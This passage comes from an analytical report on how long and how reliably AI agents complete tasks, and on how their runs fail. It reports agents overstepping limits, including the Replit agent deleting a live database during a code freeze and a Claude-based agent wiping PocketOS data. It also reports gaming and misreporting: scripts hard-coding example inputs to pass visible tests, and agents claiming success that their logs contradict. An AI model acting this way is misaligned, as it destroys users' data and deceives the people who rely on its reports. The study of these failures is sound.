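The hazard stays constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Every agent had a k significantly below 1, mostly around 0.6, and people had a k of about 0.37. Among agents with the same 50% horizon, those with a lower k succeed more often on very long tasks and less often on very short ones.

The choice of curve hardly matters near the 50% horizon and matters enormously at high reliability. These are the results of three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of 4 hours:

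| | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Logistic, odds halve with each doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 3.5 minutes | 12 seconds | 2.4 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 77 minutes | 36 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 33% |
| Success on 16-hour tasks | 6% | 20% | 20% |

The Weibull and logistic curves fit METR's data about equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but their 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. Ord concluded that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain", which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to run an agent unsupervised on work where one failure in a hundred is too many.

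The measured hazard can fall with task length even if an agent is no less likely to fail later in a task than at the start, because tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 1 hour for a given agent, the other half have a half-life of 16 hours, and the hazard is constant within every task. Average success is then 73% on one-hour tasks, 45% on four-hour tasks and 36% on eight-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that gave 73% at one hour would give 28% at four hours and 8% at eight. The hazard seems to fall in this example only because nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easier kind.

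Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved a more general result. If the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it was for o3 and GPT-5, a logistic curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Measuring the same curve more accurately can't show which of these is happening.

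Repeated runs can help test whether the hazard is constant within each task. If it is, an agent is as likely to finish a one-hour task twice in a row as to finish a two-hour task of the same kind once. Likewise, the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time should be a quarter of the ordinary 50% horizon. An analysis that Zhao cites found it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. On Zhao's assumptions, that implies a k of about 1.6, so the hazard would rise during a task. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports a rising hazard and advises companies to expect less of their agents than the simple step formula predicts.

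Even this conclusion rests on the assumption that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption by giving two openly available reasoning models the same problem at two lengths and scoring only the steps both versions shared. In all four experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the shared first steps. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to consult in the prompt. *Beyond pass@1* contains a similar result for the model GLM-4.5 Air, which failed before finishing the first subtask in 1% of short runs and 25% of very long ones.

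Some failures on long tasks may happen because the job looks large from the start, rather than because the agent has had more time to make mistakes. If so, giving an agent one file at a time, instead of all of them at once, should also improve its work on each file. Neither experiment used real code migrations, though, so a team would have to test both approaches on its own files.

### How far to trust the human times

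Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take people, which is known only roughly. METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long the work takes an expert, because the people it hires lack the background knowledge of someone who does the same work every day. A two-hour task in its suite is closer to two hours of work for a new contractor than for a regular employee.

Difficulty for agents also doesn't rise evenly with the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results on 228 tasks and fitted difficulty with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Improving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. For the same reason, a team that splits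 a 30-minute job into 5-minute pieces may gain less than the half-life formula suggests.

In a reanalysis from 29 November 2026, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler pointed out that METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a few attempts or an expert's guess. Allowing for that uncertainty widened the confidence intervals around the horizons by 14%.

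Systematic errors had a larger effect. If all the human times were off by as much as individual people typically differ, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3. A reported horizon of 4 hours could then be anything from 1.7 to 9.2 hours. METR's averages also leave out people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting those attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

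The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense, because an error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor does the same to every agent's horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the measured times for long tasks would be too short relative to those for short tasks, and agents would be improving faster than the chart shows.

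For a team choosing which jobs to give an agent, the horizon's current length matters more than its growth rate, and is also less certain. A published horizon can help the team decide what to try, but it is a poor substitute for running the agent on a sample of the team's own tasks.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, METR's suite had barely enough long tasks to measure the best agents. In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people 8 hours or longer, but only to 31. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had by then joined METR, gave the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

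On 20 November, METR published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that the leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, if the hazard were constant, the 99% horizon would reach today's 50% horizon in a little under two years, rather than the four Ord had estimated.

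If an agent has a 50% horizon of one 40-hour work week, a constant hazard would give it an 80% horizon of about 13 hours and a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes. A Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 would give an 80% horizon of about 6 hours and a 99% horizon of about 2 minutes. An agent that can finish a week's work half the time might still fail one time in a hundred on jobs that take a person a couple of minutes.

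The results were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That rating is hard to reconcile with its staff finding no design useful, and Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work.

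A likely reason for the gap is how developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training process rewards the attempts that succeed. This is easy with code and mathematics, where software can check an answer immediately. It is much harder with tasks such as choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

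In earlier studies, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when METR judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic scorer. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart imply.

Closed technical workflows resemble METR's automatically scored tasks more than its judgment tasks, because the agent can often run the test that shows whether the task is complete while it works. But in a code migration, for example, a test suite covers only part of what makes the result good. Someone has to judge whether the new code is clear enough for the next engineer to maintain, and the agent may get no feedback on that.

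## Which technical work agents complete unaided

Researchers design benchmark tasks to be scored. Companies have begun to publish success rates for the tasks their own staff give to agents. These rates are closer to ordinary work but harder to interpret, because nobody chose the tasks for measurement.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, gives the most detailed estimates of how often agents finished the company's research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that from 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded on an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs (the long computations that produce models) for problems. They succeeded on an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, which runs the finished model and delivers its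 answers to users.

OpenAI also grouped tasks by how long they would take a person:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Even in October, then, agents failed or needed help on more than half of the jobs that would take a person a morning.

### How OpenAI estimated success

These tasks had no answer key. OpenAI's earlier September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), describes the method the company used then. A model judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. It updated its methodology for the November comparison, so some of these details may have changed, but the task lengths are still estimates of human effort.

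Excluding uncertain outcomes can substantially change the measured success rate. Suppose agents attempt 100 tasks, succeed on 21 and fail on 79. If researchers abandon 40 of the failed sessions and the classifier can't tell how those ended, the measured rate is 21 out of 60, or 35%, instead of 21%. The measured rate could also be too low if researchers use good work without leaving any record that it was good.

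In September, OpenAI reported that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. Some of this help may have been unnecessary. A researcher may correct a mistake that the agent would have caught on its next step, or may have a new idea halfway through. If such tasks count against the unaided rate, 35% is a low estimate of what agents would have finished on their own. OpenAI could measure this directly by picking some runs at random and asking researchers not to intervene in them.

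OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were still finishing only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. These statements are compatible because OpenAI's definition of an intern includes human direction.

### Better agents or better-chosen tasks

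OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have assigned agents different tasks in October than in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that stronger models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the improvement.

The two rates for monitoring and serving show how large this effect could be. Agents that never improved would always complete 79% of monitoring jobs and 25% of serving jobs. Their overall success rate would still rise from 25% to 46% if researchers first tested them only on serving jobs and later on a mix of 39% monitoring and 61% serving jobs. That is nearly the whole reported increase for two-to-four-hour tasks.

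According to OpenAI's September report, agents' output grew in every category of research work between January and August, with notable increases in monitoring and technical help. OpenAI measured output in tokens, so it isn't clear how the number of tasks in each category changed.

Other changes would have pushed the success rate down. OpenAI found that its researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks more often. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of that effect, because a higher-level task is probably harder than a routine one of the same length. The same thing seems to be happening outside the company. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of individual Codex users who had submitted at least one task estimated at over eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. People who see an agent succeed tend to give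 it something harder next, so the success rate would understate how much agents have improved.

Some of the rise is very likely real, since Kinniment and colleagues also found rapid improvement on METR's tasks, which OpenAI's researchers did not help choose. OpenAI could find out how much by keeping a sample of the March tasks, restoring the code to its state at the time, and giving those tasks to the October agents.

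The distinction matters more to a forecaster than to the researchers. If the researchers have learned which jobs agents can finish, fewer of their runs fail, which helps them whatever the reason. But another company can't assume it will also get 46%, because that rate depends partly on the judgment of people who have spent most of a year finding out what these agents are good for.

### Why longer tasks went better than the formula predicts

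If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate. Squaring 46% gives 21%, but OpenAI reported 35% for the longer tasks. The March figures have a similar gap. Squaring 23% gives 5%, but OpenAI reported 13%.

One possible reason is that the tasks in the longer group were not twice as long, since both groups could have bunched near the four-hour border. If the typical lengths were 3.5 and 4.7 hours, a constant hazard would lower the success rate from 46% to 35%. Errors in the time estimates also make the groups look more alike, because a classifier that often confuses three-hour tasks with five-hour tasks will put many of them in the wrong group.

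The tasks differed in kind as well as length. Suppose agents could never finish 40% of the tasks in either group and had a constant hazard on the rest. If they finished 76% of the feasible tasks in the shorter group, they would finish 58% (76% squared) of those in the longer group. Over all tasks, that comes to 46% and 35%, which are the reported figures. The same calculation for March requires 59% of tasks to be infeasible, so "infeasible" would have to mean beyond the agents of the time, not beyond any agent.

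Researchers may also be more selective about which long tasks they give agents. They might hand over a vague two-hour task just to see what happens, but a six-hour task only if it is unusually well specified. If so, a team that gave agents all of its long tasks, including the vague ones, should expect a success rate below 35%.

All of these explanations are plausible, and four percentages are too little data to distinguish between them. On the Weibull curve from the previous section, the October rates imply a k of about 0.44, lower than the roughly 0.6 typical of agents in METR's data. A lower k would be expected if tasks inside a company vary more than those in a benchmark.

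### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

Naam draws a much bolder conclusion from the company data. He estimated METR's 80% horizons from ECI, an index that combines scores on many benchmarks, and compared them with the companies' internal 80% horizons. For the companies' own models, his estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the best models available on 1 September, his estimate was 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

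Those last two ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, whose data came with the release of its Gemini 4 Argon model. Naam attributes the difference to the way people build benchmarks. Designers favour well-defined tasks because software has to be able to score the results, and real work is far messier.

Twelve minutes sounds implausibly short for agents that finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks, but it is consistent with OpenAI's published rates. Each group of tasks can be placed at the geometric midpoint of its range, 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and a curve drawn through the two points. The results for the two kinds of curve in the previous section are:

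| | 50% horizon, March | 50% horizon, October | 80% horizon, March | 80% horizon, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Weibull | 35 minutes | 2 hours 11 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |

Naam's figure lies between the two October estimates of the 80% horizon. Both estimates are rough, because they extend a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes. The 50% horizons for October are much better supported, because they are close to task lengths that OpenAI measured and the two curves agree on them.

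The gap is also much smaller at 50%, though still large. METR's November results suggest that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, it is about 18 times OpenAI's internal figure, rather than 133 times.

Naam adds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than forecasters had predicted. The logistic curve suggests something similar for March to October, with the 80% horizon rising only from 13 to 16 minutes. But over the same months the 50% horizon more than doubled. The agents improved a lot on long tasks, and a measure that depends on near-perfect results on short tasks barely registered it. (On the Weibull curve the 80% horizon tripled, which is another reason not to lean on it.)

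The best reply to Naam, I think it is fair to put it this strongly, is about impossible tasks, an objection he lists himself.

METR times people's successful attempts, so its tasks are usually known to be possible. A researcher, however, may ask an agent to fix an experiment that cannot work. The share of impossible tasks strongly affects an 80% horizon. For example, an agent with a constant hazard and a half-life of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of about 13 hours if every task is possible. The horizon drops to 3.5 hours if 15% of tasks are impossible, and to 43 minutes if 19% are. Above 20%, the agent has no 80% horizon, even though its ability is the same in every case.

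Impossible tasks can't explain the whole gap. If an agent had a 40-hour half-life, its success rate would fall by only about 5% between OpenAI's three-hour and six-hour groups (from 46% to 44%, for example). The actual rate fell by about a quarter. The earlier calculation, in which 40% of tasks were impossible, implies a half-life of about 7 hours on the rest. By that rough estimate, the benchmark horizon is still nearly six times the internal one.

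Differences in measurement could explain some of the remaining gap. METR thinks its human times overstate how long the work would take a regular employee, and OpenAI may count a task as a failure for the agent whenever a researcher stepped in. Messier work probably explains a good part of the gap too, as Naam argues.

He also lists the objection that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. But "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and the measure relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. That is impressive work, but the share of work Claude leads under supervision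 can't be converted into an unaided success rate.

METR also assessed Anthropic and found that scores of Anthropic's models on clearly defined tasks were improving at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration, although it had no controlled experiment and Anthropic redacted much of the most informative evidence. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of Google's AI research. Some parts of the research were becoming automated, but people remained involved.

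In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. The median respondent to a company survey would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount to keep using frontier agents for three months. Researchers evidently find agents very valuable even at success rates that would be alarming in an unattended system. Neither finding establishes how long a task agents can finish alone, because agents can speed up research without finishing most of it unaided.

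Naam is right that a team shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job it can leave to an agent unchecked. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Wijk, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) proposed the time horizon partly because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear, and that meaning is still not very clear. But Naam's ratios reflect both the agents' ability and the quality of the tasks they receive. In a closed technical workflow, where someone has already removed the impossible and ambiguous jobs, agents should do better than OpenAI's overall rates suggest.

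### Office tasks and unfinished details

*Even the Best AI Agents Fail Four in Ten Everyday Tasks* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of much messier work. ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation and several partners launched on 24 November, has 100 tasks such as reconciling expenses, booking venues and sorting files. Its designers modelled them on more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. Each task comes with a workspace full of emails, spreadsheets, receipts and outdated records, and some tasks include planted malicious instructions.

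The designers tested 12 models in five harnesses, for a total of 53,100 runs. GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, completed the most tasks (62.5%). Claude Fable 5.2 completed 61.9%, and another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 61.4%.

Ninety of the tasks had 721 grading criteria in total, about eight each, and to complete a task, an agent had to meet all of its criteria. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met 94% of them would complete only about 61% of tasks. So the best agents probably got most of each task right.

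Omissions caused 51% of failures, typically when an agent had found the right information but didn't finish part of the job. In a task about planning a dinner party, agents picked the correct restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts met every requirement. The most common fault was failing to include the files that supported the budget and timing. Tests often show a coding agent what it forgot, but there is rarely a similar check when planning a dinner.

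This also makes retries less useful. Over three runs of each task, GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least once on 75.1% of tasks and all three times on 48.8%. Results were mixed on the remaining 26% or so, where another attempt might help. But someone would have to work out which attempt had succeeded, and for a reconciled expense report that could take nearly as long as doing the task.

Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 still failed a safety check. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect invoice payments in 40.3% of attempts.

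These results don't establish whether office work is harder for agents than AI research, where OpenAI's rates were lower, because the office tasks may be much shorter and the scoring is completely different. ShellBench also didn't test the companies' own consumer apps, which might do better or worse than the five harnesses. It does show how agents fail when a job has many small requirements and no built-in test.

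### What favours unattended work

Five properties seem likely to help an agent finish alone: an easy check that accurately measures whether the goal was met, fast feedback during the run, complete instructions, familiar tools, and little need for unwritten knowledge. Migrating a test file has most of these properties, while planning a dinner party has few. Because the properties usually occur together, it is hard to tell which of them matter.

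OpenAI's two extremes seem to fit the list. An agent monitoring a training run can read logs and charts, compare them with known signs of trouble, and get fresh data as the run continues. Serving code has to be fast as well as correct, often on many machines. Speed is easy to measure, but some faults appear only under heavy traffic, so a realistic test can be slow and expensive.

However, task length could also explain this difference. On the logistic curve for October, a 79% success rate corresponds to a task of about 18 minutes and a 25% rate to one of about 12 hours. If people typically spend a few minutes checking on a training run and a day or more writing serving code, task length alone would explain the gap.

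The monitoring figure may also overstate the agents' ability. If nothing goes wrong in 75% of monitoring jobs, an agent that correctly reports no problem in all of them would need to catch only 16% of the problems in the remaining jobs to reach 79% overall. Because a nearly useless monitor can have a high success rate, a team that wants an agent to watch its training runs overnight also needs to know what share of real faults it catches and how many false alarms it raises.

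Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the model and tasks the same and change one thing. Rodrigues and colleagues changed the feedback in their study of mechanical parts. Making the model look at measurements of its part raised success and sharply reduced silent failures. Nadgir and colleagues reported an even larger difference between two harnesses running GPT-5.4, but this is weaker evidence about tools because harnesses can also differ in their instructions and how they handle context.

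An agent's familiarity with a system may matter less than it seems. OpenAI's staff say that agents excel at troubleshooting the company's internal research infrastructure, which is presumably less familiar to a model than public software. Researchers now post fewer requests in one of the main channels for technical help, and one support team has stopped holding office hours. This evidence is partly anecdotal, and researchers may be working through the problems with an agent instead of leaving it to solve them. Still, clear error messages could make an unfamiliar system easier for an agent to troubleshoot than a familiar one that fails without reporting an error.

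Agents do much better on METR's automatically scored tasks than on its judgment tasks. The automatic checks may explain this gap, but training also gives agents far more practice at automatically scored work. If practice is the main reason, adding an automatic check to an unusual job will help less than the benchmark results suggest.

Unwritten knowledge is the hardest property to study because people seldom delegate the work that depends on it most. High-level planning made up a minimal share of agents' output at OpenAI, and researchers there still criticised the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". Those complaints suggest that agents would plan badly, but they don't provide a success rate, and the few planning tasks that researchers delegate are probably the ones they expect to go well.

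A team can test some of this on its own work. In the running example, it could pick two random groups of 100 files, letting the agent run the tests as it works on one group and withholding them until the end for the other. For a third group, it could give the agent a page of notes on the engineers' unwritten conventions. With success rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points between two groups could easily be chance, so this comparison would detect only large effects. Those are the effects worth finding, since a faster test suite or a page of notes may cost less than a stronger model.

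## How a run goes wrong

When an agent fails to migrate a test file, the last error message often reveals little about the cause. The agent may have misunderstood the instructions, followed a plan that couldn't work, or lost track of something it had read earlier, and any of these can end in the same failing test. The team needs to know the cause because clearer instructions won't help an agent that ran out of time.

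### Misread instructions and bad plans

In the running example, each migrated file must cover what it covered before. An agent might take that to mean keeping the same number of tests, and write ten new ones that pass but check less than the old ones. The result would then be wrong even if the agent did every later step correctly.

*The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) describes a misreading of this kind. Models were given 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts. One customer wanted the best graphics card under $900 and ended the message with "My name under my account should be set to Sarah Kim." The customer gave the name so the shop could find the account, but GPT-5 tried to change the name on it. Ritchie and colleagues think a person would have understood immediately, although the sentence is oddly worded.

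An agent can also understand the task but choose steps that can't work. When asked which customers had ordered a recalled product, Amazon's Nova 1 Pro and Mistral Medium entered the product's name in the order search's product ID field instead of looking up the ID first.

An unnecessary step can also make a run fail. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025) describes an agent that was told to check data for a linear relationship, but stopped to ask the user to confirm that the analysis should be linear. In an unattended run, nobody would answer, so the run would end there.

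### Wrong tools and lost information

When GPT-4o was looking for high-priority support tickets in the simulated shop, it entered "high" in the status field instead of the separate priority field. Mistakes like this often produce an error or an empty list, which gives the agent a chance to correct them.

Code that runs normally on a wrong assumption is more dangerous than code that crashes. In a test by Lu and colleagues, one agent had to count the functions listed on a web page. It counted every use of a particular HTML tag, but complex pages also use that tag for navigation and definitions, so the count was wrong. An agent doing a migration could make a similar mistake if it searched only for tests whose names begin with "test" and missed the others.

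Agents can also fail to use facts they have been given. Kimi K2 Turbo's instructions gave the current date as 15 September 2025, and its task was to find orders from the last week of August 2025. The model searched August 2024 but gave the year as 2025 in its answer, so nobody could have spotted the mistake from the answer alone.

Outdated files can mislead an agent too. *DuMateBench* (Niu, Zhao et al., 2026) rebuilt 200 tasks from real user sessions on DuMate, a widely used agent platform. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 ran in five harnesses with old, duplicate and conflicting files added to the workspace. With the most clutter, its score fell by about 20 points in the Hermes harness and 19 in Claude Code, but by less than 2 in DuMate's own harness. Because the model was the same throughout, the harness must account for much of the difference. However, DuMate may have had an advantage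 because the tasks came from its own users.

In a migration, the equivalent would be a repository that still contains an abandoned copy of the shared setup file.

### Loops, exhausted budgets and early stops

A single space caused trouble in two of these studies. In the study by Lu and colleagues, one agent couldn't find a column because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to fetch the whole row, got an empty table, and kept failing until it reached the limit on attempts.

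In the simulated shop, a customer asked about graphics cards from "Vortex Labs", which the database stored as "VortexLabs". Gemini 2.5 Pro found nothing and reported that the shop didn't carry the cards. Claude Sonnet 4.5 suspected the empty result was wrong and searched by product name instead. A cap on attempts eventually stops an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't help when an agent accepts a false result and finishes early.

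Raising the cap on rounds doesn't necessarily help a stuck agent. In TaskWeaver, one of the harnesses Lu and colleagues tested, the success rate climbed quickly between the third and tenth rounds and barely rose after that.

Some runs reach the time limit with the work almost done. In one task, DuMate had 30 minutes to produce 20 slides and an inspection report. It generated the slides, then spent the rest of its time checking whether anything overflowed by a few pixels, and ran out of time before it exported anything. The user would have received nothing, although a harness can sometimes recover finished work like this.

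Other runs end almost as soon as they begin. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked five models to add features to existing software, using the Codex harness. Qwen3.6 delivered nothing on any of the ten tasks, typically because it announced a plan without requesting a tool, which ends a Codex run. DeepSeek V4 Flash delivered nothing on six of the tasks, but mostly because it worked until its budget ran out without submitting anything.

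### Delivering the wrong version

An agent can test its work and then deliver a different, untested version. In another *AgentSWE* task, GPT-5.6 Sol built a program to repair bugs and reported that the final version produced the required output on both examples, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. An agent performing a migration could do the same by tidying a file after its last test run.

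Wang and colleagues compared the agents' final reports with the records of what they had done. The records contradicted nine of the 40 reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A team can therefore trust an admission of failure much more than a claim of success. The count of nine understates the number of misleading reports, because it leaves out cases where the program worked during development and failed only on later tests.

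### What three failure studies counted

Lu and colleagues carried out the oldest of the three failure studies, with models that are now more than two years old. They ran 34 small tasks in web scraping, data analysis and file handling, using three harnesses and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. 104 of the 204 runs failed. The three researchers read the logs and agreed to sort failures by phase: planning, carrying out the plan, or producing the response. Each then identified more specific causes independently, and they settled on 19 after discussion.

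The smaller model did slightly better, with 54 successes to 46. GPT-4o sometimes made a valid plan and then asked for confirmation or refused to collect data from a website.

Niu and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 failed runs each from DuMate and Claude Code, spread across four models. They read each run's log and the evaluator's feedback, then assigned one main cause:

| Main cause of failure | DuMate | Claude Code |
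|---|---|---|
| Unfinished work or exhausted budget | 14 | 16 |
| Faulty implementation or tool use | 15 | 11 |
| Misunderstood requirements or context | 7 | 18 |
| Broken environment or missing software | 12 | 3 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

The test conditions probably inflated some of these numbers. Many tasks needed software that wasn't installed, and every 45 seconds the test system had a 73% chance of starting at least one network fault. A team with a stable setup should see fewer environment failures than DuMate did.

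The table also records only one main cause of failure for each run, so if an agent misread the task and then ran out of time, one of those problems is left out. Claude Code's low count of environment failures might mean that it coped well with broken tools, or that it more often failed for another reason first.

Ritchie and colleagues had experts sort failures by the ability that seemed to be missing. The five levels, in order, are tool use, planning, adapting to surprises, keeping facts straight, and common sense. The paper gives an example of each but no counts, and reports only in general terms that weaker models mostly failed at the first two levels and stronger ones at the last two.

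The three sets of categories differ enough that the same failure could be classified differently under each. Ritchie and colleagues classified GPT-5's attempt to rename Sarah Kim's account as a failure of common sense. Niu and colleagues would probably have called it a misunderstood requirement, and Lu and colleagues a planning error. Sorting failures by phase can also hide where a problem began. Lu and colleagues assigned runs that exceeded the attempt limit to the response phase, even though the loop in their own example started with a failed lookup.

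A better way to establish a cause is to remove it and run the task again. If someone deleted the extra space in the column name and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, the space would be a convincing explanation for the failure. None of the three studies did this, and finding the right step to change in a long log is difficult.

### Passing the visible test without doing the task

An agent that can see the test can try to pass it without achieving the goal. In a migration, it might replace a precise check with one that accepts any value, or hard-code a function to return the number the test expects. *AgentSWE* measured how large the gap between passing the test and achieving the goal can be.

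In the main part of the study, a coding agent received two example cases and written requirements for a new agent, such as one that answers business questions from a database. It could submit up to ten versions, and each time it got a score and feedback on the examples. Wang and colleagues then froze the result and tested it on six hidden cases, which also covered parts of the requirements that the examples left out.

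Five models each attempted ten of these tasks, and the 50 resulting agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on the hidden cases. A high score on the examples did not predict a high score on the hidden cases. The eleven agents that finished development with 90 or more on the examples averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases, while the other 39 averaged about 11.6.

One of the eleven was a database agent written by Qwen3.6, a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. It looked for phrases from the two example requests and ran prewritten queries for each. Over ten rounds, its score on the examples rose from 38 to as high as 99. Five of the six hidden requests matched neither set of phrases, and the script quit after a hundredth of a second. The sixth failed because the script looked for a table that didn't exist.

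Wang and colleagues describe only this one of the eleven as hard-coding its examples, so the 9.9 figure shouldn't be read as a rate of cheating. Much of the gap has other causes. Two examples can't cover a long list of requirements, and the hidden cases were designed to test the rest. The scoring was also severe. A program that crashed got zero, and 58% of the hidden runs with a usable log crashed, timed out or otherwise failed to qualify for grading. Reading the code wouldn't have revealed the problem. A model that reviewed the code without running it gave almost the same average score to agents that scored zero (44.2) as to those that didn't (45.8), excluding Qwen3.6's agents.

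A separate group of tasks gives a fairer comparison, because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. The models had to improve an existing agent's benchmark score. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the hidden ones. In the most extreme case, DeepSeek V4 Pro had its agent choose a ready-made procedure based on keywords in the request. The agent's score rose 59 points on the visible cases and fell 15 on the hidden ones.

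More examples helped only up to a point. Agents built to translate scientific PDFs scored zero with no examples, averaged 34 with two, and averaged 33 with four. Agents built to make slides fell from 34 to 15 when given four examples instead of two. However, each average comes from three attempts, and results varied a lot. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 33, 33 and 91 on three attempts at the same software-editing task under the same conditions.

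A file migration is less exposed to this problem than building a new agent, because the migrated file only has to work in one known codebase and its visible tests are the ones the team wants to keep. But a test suite checks only some of what the code should do. A build repair that special-cases the failing test's input would pass the test and look finished, but the fault would return when a user entered something else.

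### Damage outside the task

In the best-known case of an agent damaging something it had no reason to touch, Replit's agent deleted a database in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, had spent nine days building an app with the agent and had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change. According to SaaStr, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, it ran destructive commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

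The freeze was only an instruction that Replit's software didn't enforce. Replit also used a single database for testing and live data, which SaaStr hadn't realised. As a result, a command that would have been harmless on a test copy destroyed the real records.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually, as Fortune (2025) reported. Replit's guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr accuses the agent of trying to conceal what it had done, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so its false claim about the rollback may have been just a bad guess. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of why it acted as it did, because a model can generate a plausible explanation afterward whatever the real cause was.

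Replit responded by separating test databases from live ones. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent now reads live data through a read-only copy. This protects the data much better than another warning, which the agent could have ignored as it did the previous eleven.

Similar accidents have continued with newer models. In April 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database and its backups at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* reports that the disruption lasted more than 30 hours, though the company eventually recovered the data.

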